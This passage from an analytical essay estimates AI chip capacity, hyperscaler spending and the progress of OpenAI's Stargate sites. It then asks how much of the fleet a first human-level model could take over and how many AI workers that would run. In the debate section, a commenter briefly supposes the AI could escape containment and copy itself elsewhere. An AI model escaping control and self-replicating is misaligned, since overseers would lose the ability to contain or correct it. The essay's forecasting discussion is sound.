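Neither Amazon nor Alphabet has given a figure for 2027 capex. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". udn's report gives a figure of over $300 billion for Alphabet, but it quotes the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, as forecasting only a large increase, with details to follow after the fourth quarter. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion for the four companies is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down. Alphabet's contracts support its forecast of an increase, though not a specific amount. At the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations.

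These totals include some spending that has little to do with AI. Only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter went to AWS. The totals also leave out data centers that the four companies use without owning. Meta, for example, holds only 20 percent of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Oracle, SoftBank and the neoclouds are not included either. *AI data centers*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent.

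### From a dollar to a running chip

In the third quarter, Google put about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment and 35 percent into data centers. Microsoft put about 75 percent of its capital spending into short-lived assets, mostly chips, up from 50 percent a year earlier.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* finds nearly the same split using the cost of whole sites. It estimates $38 billion per gigawatt of *IT power*, the electricity that servers and network equipment can draw. Of this, $26 billion pays for servers and networks, and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. A site's total demand, including cooling and other overheads, is its *facility power*, which is typically 20 to 40 percent higher than its IT power. Builders often quote facility power, which costs about $30 billion per gigawatt because each gigawatt supports fewer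 servers. These are one-off costs, whereas Amodei's $10 to $15 billion was for using a gigawatt for a year.

OpenAI's largest data center, in Abilene, Texas, can serve as a worked example. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that it cost $31.2 billion, has 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power and holds chips worth 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing these figures by one another gives three conversion rates:

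- $31.2 billion ÷ 0.824 GW = $37.9 billion per gigawatt
- 1,019,000 ÷ 0.824 GW = 1.24 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt
- $31.2 billion ÷ 1,019,000 = about $30,600 per H100-equivalent

Each $1 billion spent at Abilene bought about 26 MW of IT power and 33,000 H100-equivalents. About $680 million went to servers and networks, and the other $320 million to the site.

The first rate can't confirm the $38 billion estimate, because Epoch AI used that estimate to calculate Abilene's cost. The true cost may be several billion dollars higher. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, the head of Crusoe, which built the site, said its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. An empty building with a power supply normally costs $9 to $11 billion per gigawatt.

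Computing power per gigawatt varies a good deal between sites. Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses Amazon's own chips, has about 0.8 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that a site under construction in Shackelford County, near Abilene, will have 3.6 million H100-equivalents on 1.4 GW of IT power, at a cost of $53 billion. That is 2.6 million per gigawatt and about $14,600 per H100-equivalent, so a dollar spent there should buy twice as much computing power as a dollar spent at Abilene. Even if capital spending stopped growing, the computing power that companies add each year would therefore keep rising for a while.

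### The size and growth of the fleet

Nobody publishes a count of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number by combining chipmakers' reported revenue with prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. It compares chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second. Most of its 90 percent intervals span a factor of two, or about 1.5 times in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia numbers, because Nvidia discloses the most, and least confident in its numbers for Amazon's Trainium chips.

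By this method, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though some were still on their way into data centers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes a lag of one or two quarters between delivery and operation. About 16 million would have been running at that date with a one-quarter lag, or about 12 million with a two-quarter lag.

An Epoch AI analysis published by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in October 2026 finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a higher rate of 3.3 times a year, with a 90 percent interval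 of 2.7 to 4.1. That rate comes from an older Epoch AI estimate that starts in 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023, which makes 2.5 the better guide to the next few years.

The growth rate of 2.5 times a year describes quarterly sales, not the total stock, but if sales grow steadily, the stock soon grows at the same rate. The latest quarter would then make up about a fifth of everything sold so far. Epoch AI's figures fit this pattern, with about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents dating from the last quarter of 2025. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips* is similar, with computing capacity growing 2.6 times in a year.

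Carrying the trend forward from the end of 2025 gives the following fleet.

| End of year | Sold to date (H100-equivalents) | Running, one to two quarters behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (estimate) | 20 million | 12–16 million |
| 2026 | 50 million | 32–40 million |
| 2027 | 125 million | 80–100 million |
| 2028 | 310 million | 200–250 million |

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the arrival of advanced AI, projected 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. It assumed slightly slower growth, by a factor of 2.25 a year.

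By 2028 the growth rate matters more than the error in today's count. Growth of 3.3 times a year would bring the total sold to about 720 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, while annual doubling would bring it to 160 million. Adding 75 million H100-equivalents in 2027 would cost about $1.3 trillion and take about 34 GW of IT power, at the 2.2 million per gigawatt that Epoch AI expects from Shackelford's first buildings. If the four hyperscalers spend $1 trillion, other builders could plausibly cover the rest. The 2028 addition would take some 65 GW and $2.5 trillion, even with the best chips Epoch AI expects by then. Amodei's forecast of new capacity is similar for 2027 and about 50% higher for 2028. The 2027 addition is within reach of present plans, but the 2028 addition would require spending to almost double again.

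Epoch AI notes that H100-equivalents measure training capacity better than inference capacity because they leave out memory. Jason Li at Epoch AI took memory and the links between chips into account and found that the world's capacity for *agentic inference*, in which a model works through a long task step by step, had grown 4.6 times in a year. The table may therefore understate how fast the capacity to run AI workers grows.

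Most of these chips belong to a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google and Meta alone owned about a third. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies from vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases, and lists a sizeable minority under "Other". It tracks owners, who are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing, and together with Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) they accounted for about 20 to 30 percent of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. The United States has received 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 and China about 10 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

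### Stargate

In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate with Oracle and SoftBank, a $500 billion plan to build data centers for its own models, with a target of 10 GW of capacity in the United States by 2029. The name covers several separate arrangements. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the sites OpenAI planned with Oracle were apparently outside the joint venture and did not involve SoftBank. Oracle agreed with OpenAI in July 2025 to invest over $300 billion in 4.5 GW of capacity, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*.

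OpenAI usually owns neither the building nor the chips. In New Mexico, for example, two developers are building the campus, Oracle is the tenant for 18 years, and OpenAI is Oracle's customer, according to Cleanview. The data center directory Baxtel lists SoftBank's SB Energy as the landlord in Milam County, Texas, and an OpenAI affiliate as the tenant on a 15-year lease. Each site depends on several companies staying solvent and willing to continue, although a new tenant can replace one that leaves.

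Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) surveyed seven American sites in April 2026. The table takes updated completion dates for Abilene and Shackelford County from Epoch AI's later pages.

| Site | Developer | Chip owner | Planned facility power | Estimated completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | November 2028 |
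| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | Oracle | 2.2 GW | end of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | end of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | end of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | end of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | under 0.3 GW | unknown |

Together they come to over 9 GW, enough to run nearly as much computing power as the world had bought by the end of 2025.

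Epoch AI monitors such sites using satellite images. Its analysts count the fans on the cooling units and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, which tells them how much power the servers can use. They infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, unless someone has disclosed it. About 80 percent of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure.

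It is harder to see from above whether the chips inside a finished building are running. In its April survey, Epoch AI counted four buildings and 0.6 GW as operational at Abilene. Five days later, Epoch AI's *Changelog* corrected this to two buildings and about 0.3 GW, because a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of IT power was in use. On September 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. Oracle gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimates that they started up around November 1, based on how long an earlier building took to get from the same stage to operation.

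Abilene is the only Stargate site known to be running. Epoch AI found no power online in Shackelford County in July 2026 and expects the first of ten buildings there to open in August 2027. Epoch AI also reports construction at three other sites. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes earthworks and the first structural work in June, *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* shows two buildings about halfway roofed, and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* lists 988 MW of IT power expected at the end of 2028.

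### The ten gigawatts of April 2026

In April 2026, when two buildings were running at Abilene, OpenAI declared that it had reached its 10 GW goal years early. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI had contracted 3 GW of this in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon. OpenAI was therefore counting contracted capacity. At the end of 2025, all the servers running its services drew 1.9 GW and were spread across several cloud companies, according to LeMagIT's *IA américaine : Stargate abandonne son premier datacenter*.

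OpenAI has nonetheless added capacity quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists OpenAI's disclosed capacity as 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later, so it roughly tripled in a year. If it kept tripling annually, OpenAI would have 10 GW running around the middle of 2027. Most of that capacity would have to come from other companies' data centers, since hardly any of the unfinished Stargate buildings will be open by then.

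OpenAI decided against expanding Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, paused a project in the United Kingdom because of high energy costs, and dropped one in Norway. LeMagIT reported that OpenAI had abandoned the whole Abilene site, but Oracle's later deliveries to OpenAI show that it cancelled only the expansion. Microsoft then arranged with Crusoe to take 900 MW next to the site. Cancelling the expansion therefore changed who would use the chips, but may not have reduced the number installed worldwide.

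In August 2026, OpenAI also signed its largest lease yet, for a campus that SB Energy plans to build in Ohio beside its new gas power plant. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that the lease runs for 20 years and that the first 800 MW should start in 2028, with construction continuing through 2032. The 10 GW in the headline is the site's power supply; Tom's Hardware put the data center at 8 GW. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW. It has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI cancels the lease and nobody else wants the campus, and to pay up to $105 billion towards any loss on a sale. Those guarantees make the campus more likely to be built, but only a tenth of its capacity will be open before 2029 if the rest opens after the first phase.

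### How Stargate compares with other sites

Crusoe, which put gas turbines on the site, built Abilene's first two buildings in about a year, faster than any project Cleanview had measured. The next two were due in March 2026. Epoch AI had guessed they would come online in late May, but according to Cleanview they were still not online in June. Problems with power and cooling equipment also took the site offline for days at a time in the first winter.

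Amazon began its New Carlisle site for Anthropic at about the same time and used grid power. The site had 500 MW ready in June 2025 and passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. Cleanview concludes that the first gigawatt data center ran on grid power. Abilene has since overtaken New Carlisle in computing power, however, because its Nvidia chips do more computation per watt.

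| Site | User or owner | IT power, November 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX's xAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

In September 2024 the largest site in the world had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened that summer, according to Epoch AI. Stargate's first site, Abilene, has roughly kept pace with its rivals, taking about 29 months from land clearing to its full 1.2 GW. Stargate's later sites could also reach a gigawatt by the end of 2028 if they are built as fast. Builders started the five large unfinished ones between August 2025 and early 2026, which leaves at least 33 months for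 each. The median time from land clearing to 1 GW at past sites is similar to Abilene's, at 2 to 2.5 years. At that pace, the Milam County site, which crews began clearing in September 2025, would reach 1 GW in about January 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a later date, the end of 2028, because delays are more common than early finishes.

### What delays mean for 2027 and 2028

The figures for announced, contracted and operating capacity overlap, so adding them together would count the same data centers two or three times.

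| Stage | Date | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced: Stargate's goal for 2029 | January 2025 | 10 GW |
| Planned: the seven American Stargate sites | April 2026 | over 9 GW |
| Contracted: all of OpenAI's American capacity | April 2026 | 10 GW |
| Contracted: Ohio campus, to be built through 2032 | August 2026 | 8 GW, or 10 GW counting its power supply |
| Operating: all servers running OpenAI's services | end of 2025 | 1.9 GW |
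| Operating: Abilene, as Oracle implied | April 2026 | 0.2 GW IT, about 0.3 GW facility |
| Operating: Abilene, as Oracle confirmed | September 2026 | 0.6 GW IT, about 0.9 GW facility |
| Operating: Abilene, as Epoch AI estimates | November 2026 | 0.8 GW IT, about 1.2 GW facility |
| Operating: 99 sites worldwide that Epoch AI tracks | November 2026 | 15.7 GW IT, 20.4 GW facility |

The last row covers perhaps 45 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. If it covers the same share of AI's electrical power, about 35 GW of IT capacity is running worldwide.

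When the fleet grows this fast, a short delay can leave it much smaller than planned. If every delivery in the world slipped by three months, the fleet at any date would be about 20 percent smaller. A six-month slip would make it 37 percent smaller, and a one-year slip 60 percent.

The delays reported so far are much smaller than that. Late deliveries left Microsoft's third-quarter spending $4.8 billion below its plan, and some of that capacity will now arrive in the first half of 2027. At Abilene's prices, $4.8 billion buys about 160,000 H100-equivalents, less than half a percent of the chips likely to be running at the end of 2026. The delay would matter more if it were a sign that buildings are late across the industry. If they are, and chipmakers keep delivering, chips will pile up uninstalled, and Epoch AI's sales figures will overstate how many are running. If chips took three quarters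 to go from sale to operation instead of one or two, about 63 million H100-equivalents would be running at the end of 2027 instead of 80 to 100 million.

Stargate can have little effect on the 2027 total, because Epoch AI expects only three of the Shackelford buildings to open that year, with about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1 percent of the fleet. Delays are a greater risk at the end of 2028, when Epoch expects most of the remaining capacity to become ready within a few months. New Mexico's Land Office has already blocked a gas pipeline to Stargate's site in the state, and Cleanview thinks further objections could delay the project by years. If all five large unfinished sites were not ready by the end of 2028, the world would have about 17 million fewer H100-equivalents, or 7 to 8 percent of the fleet on the trend above. The loss would affect OpenAI far more, since those sites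 account for about 8 GW of its planned capacity.

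## How much of the existing fleet a new model could take over

When a human-level model first exists, nearly all the world's AI chips will already be busy. Some will be running older models for customers, some will be training new ones, and others will be choosing which videos people see on Instagram. The new model can only have chips that someone takes away from these uses. As a formula:

**Takeover share = (developer's share of the fleet × part it gives to the new model) + share it obtains from others**

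The share of chips a new model could take over from other users depends on who owns the chips, what contracts cover them, whether they can run the model well, and how much their current users would pay to keep them.

### What the laboratories use their chips for

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI used about 44 percent of its computing power for inference in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes that year's split between inference and research and development (R&D) as roughly even, with more going to R&D in 2024. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so inference took about 40 percent of the combined spending.

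Anthropic's IPO prospectus gives newer figures. The table follows the arithmetic in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

| Use of Anthropic's compute, January to June 2026 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.4 billion | at most 27% |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.6 billion | at most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.9 billion | at least 66% |

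A year earlier, paying customers had taken up to 44 percent. Their share fell even though revenue grew fourteenfold and Anthropic said customers wanted more computing than it had. Anthropic therefore kept most of its chips for its own work when it could have sold more time on them. A developer with a human-level model might do the same. However, "internal use" includes running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, which is also inference, so more than a third of the chips may already have been running finished models.

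The final training run accounts for only a small part of a developer's R&D computing. This weakens the case for an overhang, which depends on the training cluster becoming free when training ends. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, and it found that final runs were also a small share at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer would have to cut back on experiments to free most of its R&D chips, and it might want to run more experiments once it had AI workers to design them.

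Reassigning the chips themselves to a new model is easier. Anthropic runs its computing as one pool for all its work, and it announced that its 2026 agreement with Amazon provides up to 5 GW "to train and run Claude". Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work in step, so the slowest ones delay the rest. Copies of a finished model can run independently, each on a small group of chips.

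This lets a cluster that is no longer good for training still serve customers. Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center, contains three generations of chips. Tom's Hardware, citing a report by the financial firm Mirae Asset, reports that xAI moved its main training work to the newer Colossus 2. In May 2026, xAI agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) puts the deal at more than 300 MW and about 220,000 chips, for both training and inference.

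### Who controls the chips

The developer can reassign the chips it already controls without anyone else's permission. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each of five leading laboratories used at the end of 2025. The last column shows each estimate as a share of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the time.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
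| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 6–8% |
| xAI | 0.6 million | 4–5% |
| All five | 6.1 million | 38–51% |

The DeepMind and Meta figures are the least certain, because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide their chips. DeepMind could have had from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

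The leading developers' shares of the fleet are probably growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. If about 35 GW of AI capacity is running worldwide, that is roughly 15 percent each. A developer whose share grows by a third each year doubles it in about two and a half years, so one developer could plausibly have a quarter of the fleet by the end of 2028. After that, it would have to grow more slowly or drive faster construction across the whole industry.

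Long contracts give OpenAI and Anthropic much of an owner's control over the chips they rent. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports a Reuters finding that about 80 percent of Anthropic's $518 billion in computing commitments either could not be canceled or had to be paid for regardless of use. Those terms are a burden if demand falls, but they make it hard for a rival to take the chips.

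Anthropic's agreement with xAI is less secure. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. If xAI developed a human-level model first, it could take back its data centers within months. If Anthropic developed one first, xAI could threaten to end the agreement unless Anthropic paid more.

Cloud companies also run the laboratories' models on chips that the laboratories may not be able to reassign. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft offered OpenAI's models using up to a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI itself had. These chips already serve the same kind of customer, so a cloud company could switch them to a new model fairly easily once it agreed terms with the developer.

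### Whether the developer could outbid everyone else

*Counting AGIs* bases its estimates on the chips used in the training run. It argues that competing companies would crowd one another out of the market for computing, so a developer could rely only on capacity it had built. A government that developed the model would probably refuse to run it on outside computers for security reasons.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. Suppose only company A has a model that can do any remote job as well as a highly skilled person. A can outbid every other customer for a cloud company's chips, then spend its earnings on more chips until it has rented most of the world's supply. If company B develops a similar model, A and B will bid against each other, but the chips will run human-level AI whichever company wins. Competition may therefore reduce one developer's share of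 the fleet without reducing the total share that runs such models.

Byrnes accepted that a government or a cautious company might keep its model on its own computers, but expected this to last only a few months. Others could steal the model or develop their own, or the AI could escape and copy itself elsewhere.

The commenter ryan_b replied that company A would earn money only as fast as customers decided to spend it, and that cloud companies would have to honour their existing contracts. He expected company A to gain only a small fraction of the world's computing in the first round of buying, though he thought this could still greatly increase the number of AI workers. One of the essay's co-authors agreed that contracts would tie up some of the chips, and said it wasn't obvious how quickly a developer could get more.

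The essay also suggested that the first human-level models might stay contained for some time if technical progress stalled, governments paused development, companies kept their own safety commitments, or a war over Taiwan stopped chip production. Byrnes answered that most of these would delay the next model without stopping the present one from spreading. He is right about the war, since chips already in data centers could still run the model. But a pause or a safety commitment could also forbid a developer to run the model on more chips, as Byrnes conceded for safety commitments.

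His argument also depends on how much computing an AI worker needs. The most a developer can afford to pay for an hour on one H100-equivalent is

**highest affordable rent = hourly value of an AI worker's output ÷ H100-equivalents per worker**

Suppose the work is worth $50 an hour, the low end of Epoch AI's range for a software engineer's pay. If an AI worker needs 2 H100-equivalents, the developer can pay up to $25 an hour for each. If it needs 20, the limit is $2.50. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour in 2024, and rents rose by around 30 percent in early 2026, so $2.50 is a reasonable guess at today's price. A developer whose AI workers each needed 20 H100-equivalents could barely match other renters, let alone outbid them. The limit would also fall if AI workers became so plentiful that their work lost value.

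ryan_b and the co-author are probably right about the first weeks, when the developer would have its own chips and whatever it could find on the short-term market. Anthropic already pays more per unit on that market than under its long contracts.

Over several months, Byrnes has the better case if AI workers are cheap enough to run. Anthropic and xAI are direct competitors, yet they signed agreements worth up to $120.5 billion between May and October 2026. The rent will be about $3.1 billion a month once xAI delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Anthropic's entire computing bill in the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion, or less than $1.9 billion a month, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). So a developer can rent a great deal of capacity from a rival within about seven months, even without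 a human-level model.

The developer could also rent chips with cash on hand, before the new model earned any revenue. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). At $2.50 an hour each, that would rent 6 million H100-equivalents for a year, or 15 to 19 percent of the chips likely to be running at the end of 2026. This is an upper limit, because Anthropic needs the money for its existing commitments and such a large purchase would drive up rents. OpenAI has less money to spare, since it expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026).

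A developer could also borrow money to rent existing chips. Epoch AI found that large investors seem willing to finance computing capacity in return for Anthropic's promise of long-term payments, at least when a supplier such as Google or Broadcom takes on part of the risk. That financing pays for new equipment, but investors who accept such promises because of today's models would probably also lend a company with human-level AI the money to rent chips already in use.

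As contracts run out over several years, Byrnes's argument becomes even stronger for the fleet as a whole. It remains weaker for a single developer, because rivals will have reserved much of the new capacity. Anthropic has already arranged chip deliveries for 2028 to 2031. Determined governments could also keep the model off most of the fleet for years.

### Whether older chips can run the model

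The chips that run a model must have enough memory to hold its *parameters*, the numbers that record the strength of its connections. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte if each one is stored in 8 bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server links eight of them, for a total of 640 gigabytes. The model would need two servers, and data moves more slowly between servers than within one. Nvidia's newer GB200 system links 72 chips with about 13 terabytes of memory, so it could easily hold the same model.

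Memory *bandwidth*, the speed at which chips read from their memory, limits how fast the model can generate text. For each token, the chips must read all the parameters used to produce it. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters per token. If it uses 300 billion, stored at 8 bits each, eight H100s could read them about 90 times a second, which would normally limit a single conversation to about 90 tokens a second.

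The chips can serve many conversations with each reading, which is why a server's total output is much higher. But they must also read each conversation's own record of the text so far. The longer the records, the fewer conversations fit in memory and the more time the chips spend reading. An AI worker that spends days on a project would have a particularly long record.

H100s are better suited to this work than you might expect from their age. A GB200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents but has only 2.3 times the memory and 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100, so H100s have slightly more of both per H100-equivalent. Their main disadvantages are that fewer of them are linked together and that they can't do 4-bit arithmetic, which newer chips do about twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic. They also use about 75 percent more electricity per H100-equivalent, by Epoch AI's figures, so an owner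 short of power may replace them even though they still work.

Chips from different makers need different software. UA.News reports that Anthropic has built a system that spreads its work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Anthropic could therefore use almost any spare capacity, while a developer that had used only Nvidia chips might need months to adapt its model to Google's.

Old hardware will matter less the later human-level AI arrives. If sales keep growing as they have since 2024, chips sold before 2026 will make up 40 percent of all computing power sold by the end of 2026, 16 percent by the end of 2027, and 6 percent by the end of 2028. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, nearly all the fleet would be chips no more than three years old.

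### What would be given up as rents rise

A new model could most easily take over chips that nobody is using. Few were idle in early 2026, when rental rates were rising, but late in the year The Information ran a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If that continues, a new model could start on idle chips without displacing other users.

The new model would next displace uses that bring in little money. A developer could limit free access, which uses up to 7 percent of Anthropic's computing. Smaller AI companies that rent chips at market prices could also lose them, because their rents would rise just as their customers moved to the better model. Companies that use AI to generate images, study proteins or control robots might keep their customers, but some could not afford a much higher rent.

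Paying customers of present models are harder to displace. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving them, before paying its sales partners. If an H100-equivalent rents for $2.50 an hour, it brings in about $17 of revenue an hour. But many of these customers would want the new model, so Anthropic could replace the old one without losing the revenue. It would probably keep the old model for simple requests if the new one cost much more to run.

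Advertising companies also have good reason to keep their chips. Recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements, used about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025, according to outside estimates that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI thinks that improving these systems could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta. If the benefit were $20 to $50 billion a year, and the systems used half of the 2.3 million H100-equivalents Meta owned at the end of 2025, each H100-equivalent they used would bring in $2 to $5 an hour. Meta could then earn more by renting some of them out at $10 an hour. It would not rent out all of them, because losing the last ones would damage its main business far more than losing the first.

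A developer able to pay $25 an hour could therefore displace most current uses, except the core ones that owners would keep at almost any price. If it could pay only $2.50, it would be limited to its own chips and idle ones.

### A range for the takeover share

The estimates below are rough judgements, based on the evidence above, for about six months after the threshold. The first three rows assume only one developer has a human-level model by then, and the last three assume all five leading laboratories do. The share given to the new model already allows for chips that can't run it well.

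| Case | Share of fleet controlled | Part given to the new model | Share obtained from others | Takeover share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, low | 8% | 25% | 0% | 2% |
| One developer, middle | 15% | 60% | 1% | 10% |
| One developer, high | 25% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Whole fleet, low | 40% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Whole fleet, middle | 50% | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| Whole fleet, high | 65% | 80% | 18% | 70% |

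In the low cases, the new model replaces older ones for paying customers, while research goes on as before. Security rules or expensive AI workers prevent the developers from renting more chips. The single developer controls about as much of the fleet as Anthropic did at the end of 2025.

The middle cases assume that the new model also takes over free access and about 40 percent of the computing now used for R&D. If a developer divides its computing as Anthropic does, that comes to 60 percent of its chips. The single developer has the share of the fleet that OpenAI and Anthropic may each reach by the end of 2026. It gets another 1 percent of the fleet through a deal somewhat smaller, relative to the fleet, than the one for Colossus 1.

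In the high cases, developers keep only a fifth of their chips for other work, and their AI workers earn enough to outbid most other users. The single developer's extra 10 percent is roughly what it could rent for a year with $131 billion if rents rose by half. When all five laboratories have such a model, they obtain about half of the chips they don't already control, and the rest stay with governments, advertising systems and customers still under contract.

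## How many human-level AI workers the fleet could run

About 36 million H100-equivalents will probably be running at the end of 2026, based on the middle of the range above. A developer with 10 percent of them would have 3.6 million for its new model, and five laboratories with a combined 35 percent would have 12.6 million. The number of AI workers they could run depends on how much compute each worker needs, which nobody can measure until a human-level model exists. Forecasters have estimated it from the human brain, the size of training runs, and the number of tokens that current models use.

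Many of these estimates count *copies*, each of which does as much work per hour as a person. Chips can run 24 hours a day, while a full-time employee works about eight, so a copy running nonstop does the work of three employees. If a copy needs 3 H100-equivalents, the compute per full-time worker replaced is therefore 1 H100-equivalent. An estimate that counts workers will be three times as high as one that counts copies, even if both are based on the same assumptions about the AI.

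### Estimates from the brain

The figure of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain comes from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy. *Counting AGIs* quotes Carlsmith as saying that this is more likely than not enough to do tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, which may be very hard to create.

In October 2025, Epoch AI applied the figure to OpenAI's chips. It estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 480,000 of them for inference. Partly because memory bandwidth holds the chips back, Epoch AI assumed that they reach only 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed, which gives about 10^25 FLOP a day. A brain at 10^15 FLOP per second does 8.64 × 10^19 in a day, so the number of brains is

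**10^25 ÷ (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 116,000,**

which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Each brain takes about 4 H100-equivalents. Since a brain that never rests does three people's work, compute per worker is about 1.4 H100-equivalents. With Cotra's figure of 10^16 it would be 14.

This method doesn't depend on how good today's models are, which is useful because human-level AI doesn't exist yet. But AI software may be much more or much less efficient than a brain, and the brain also does things that an AI doing office work wouldn't need to do, such as controlling a body.

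### Estimates from the training run

Another approach is to ask what the computing power that trained the model could do afterwards. In 2022 Karnofsky made this calculation in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed that a human-level model takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run, a tenth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Then

**10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years.**

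Whoever trained the model could run several hundred million copies of it for a year each with the same amount of computing that the training took. Karnofsky compared that number of copies to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. With a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2026, the same calculation gives only 300,000 copies for a year.

Karnofsky's method gives more copies as training runs grow, because developers usually train larger models on more data. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much data, training takes a hundred times as much computing, but running each copy takes only ten times as much. The computing used for training can then run ten times as many copies as before.

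The million copies in the 2024 post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* each produce 40 tokens a second, or about 3.5 million a day. To convert this into a number of workers, you need to know how many tokens a day's work takes, which the post doesn't estimate.

### Epoch AI's count of tokens

Epoch AI's main estimate, from the same October 2025 analysis, divides the tokens OpenAI's models generate in a day by the tokens one worker would need.

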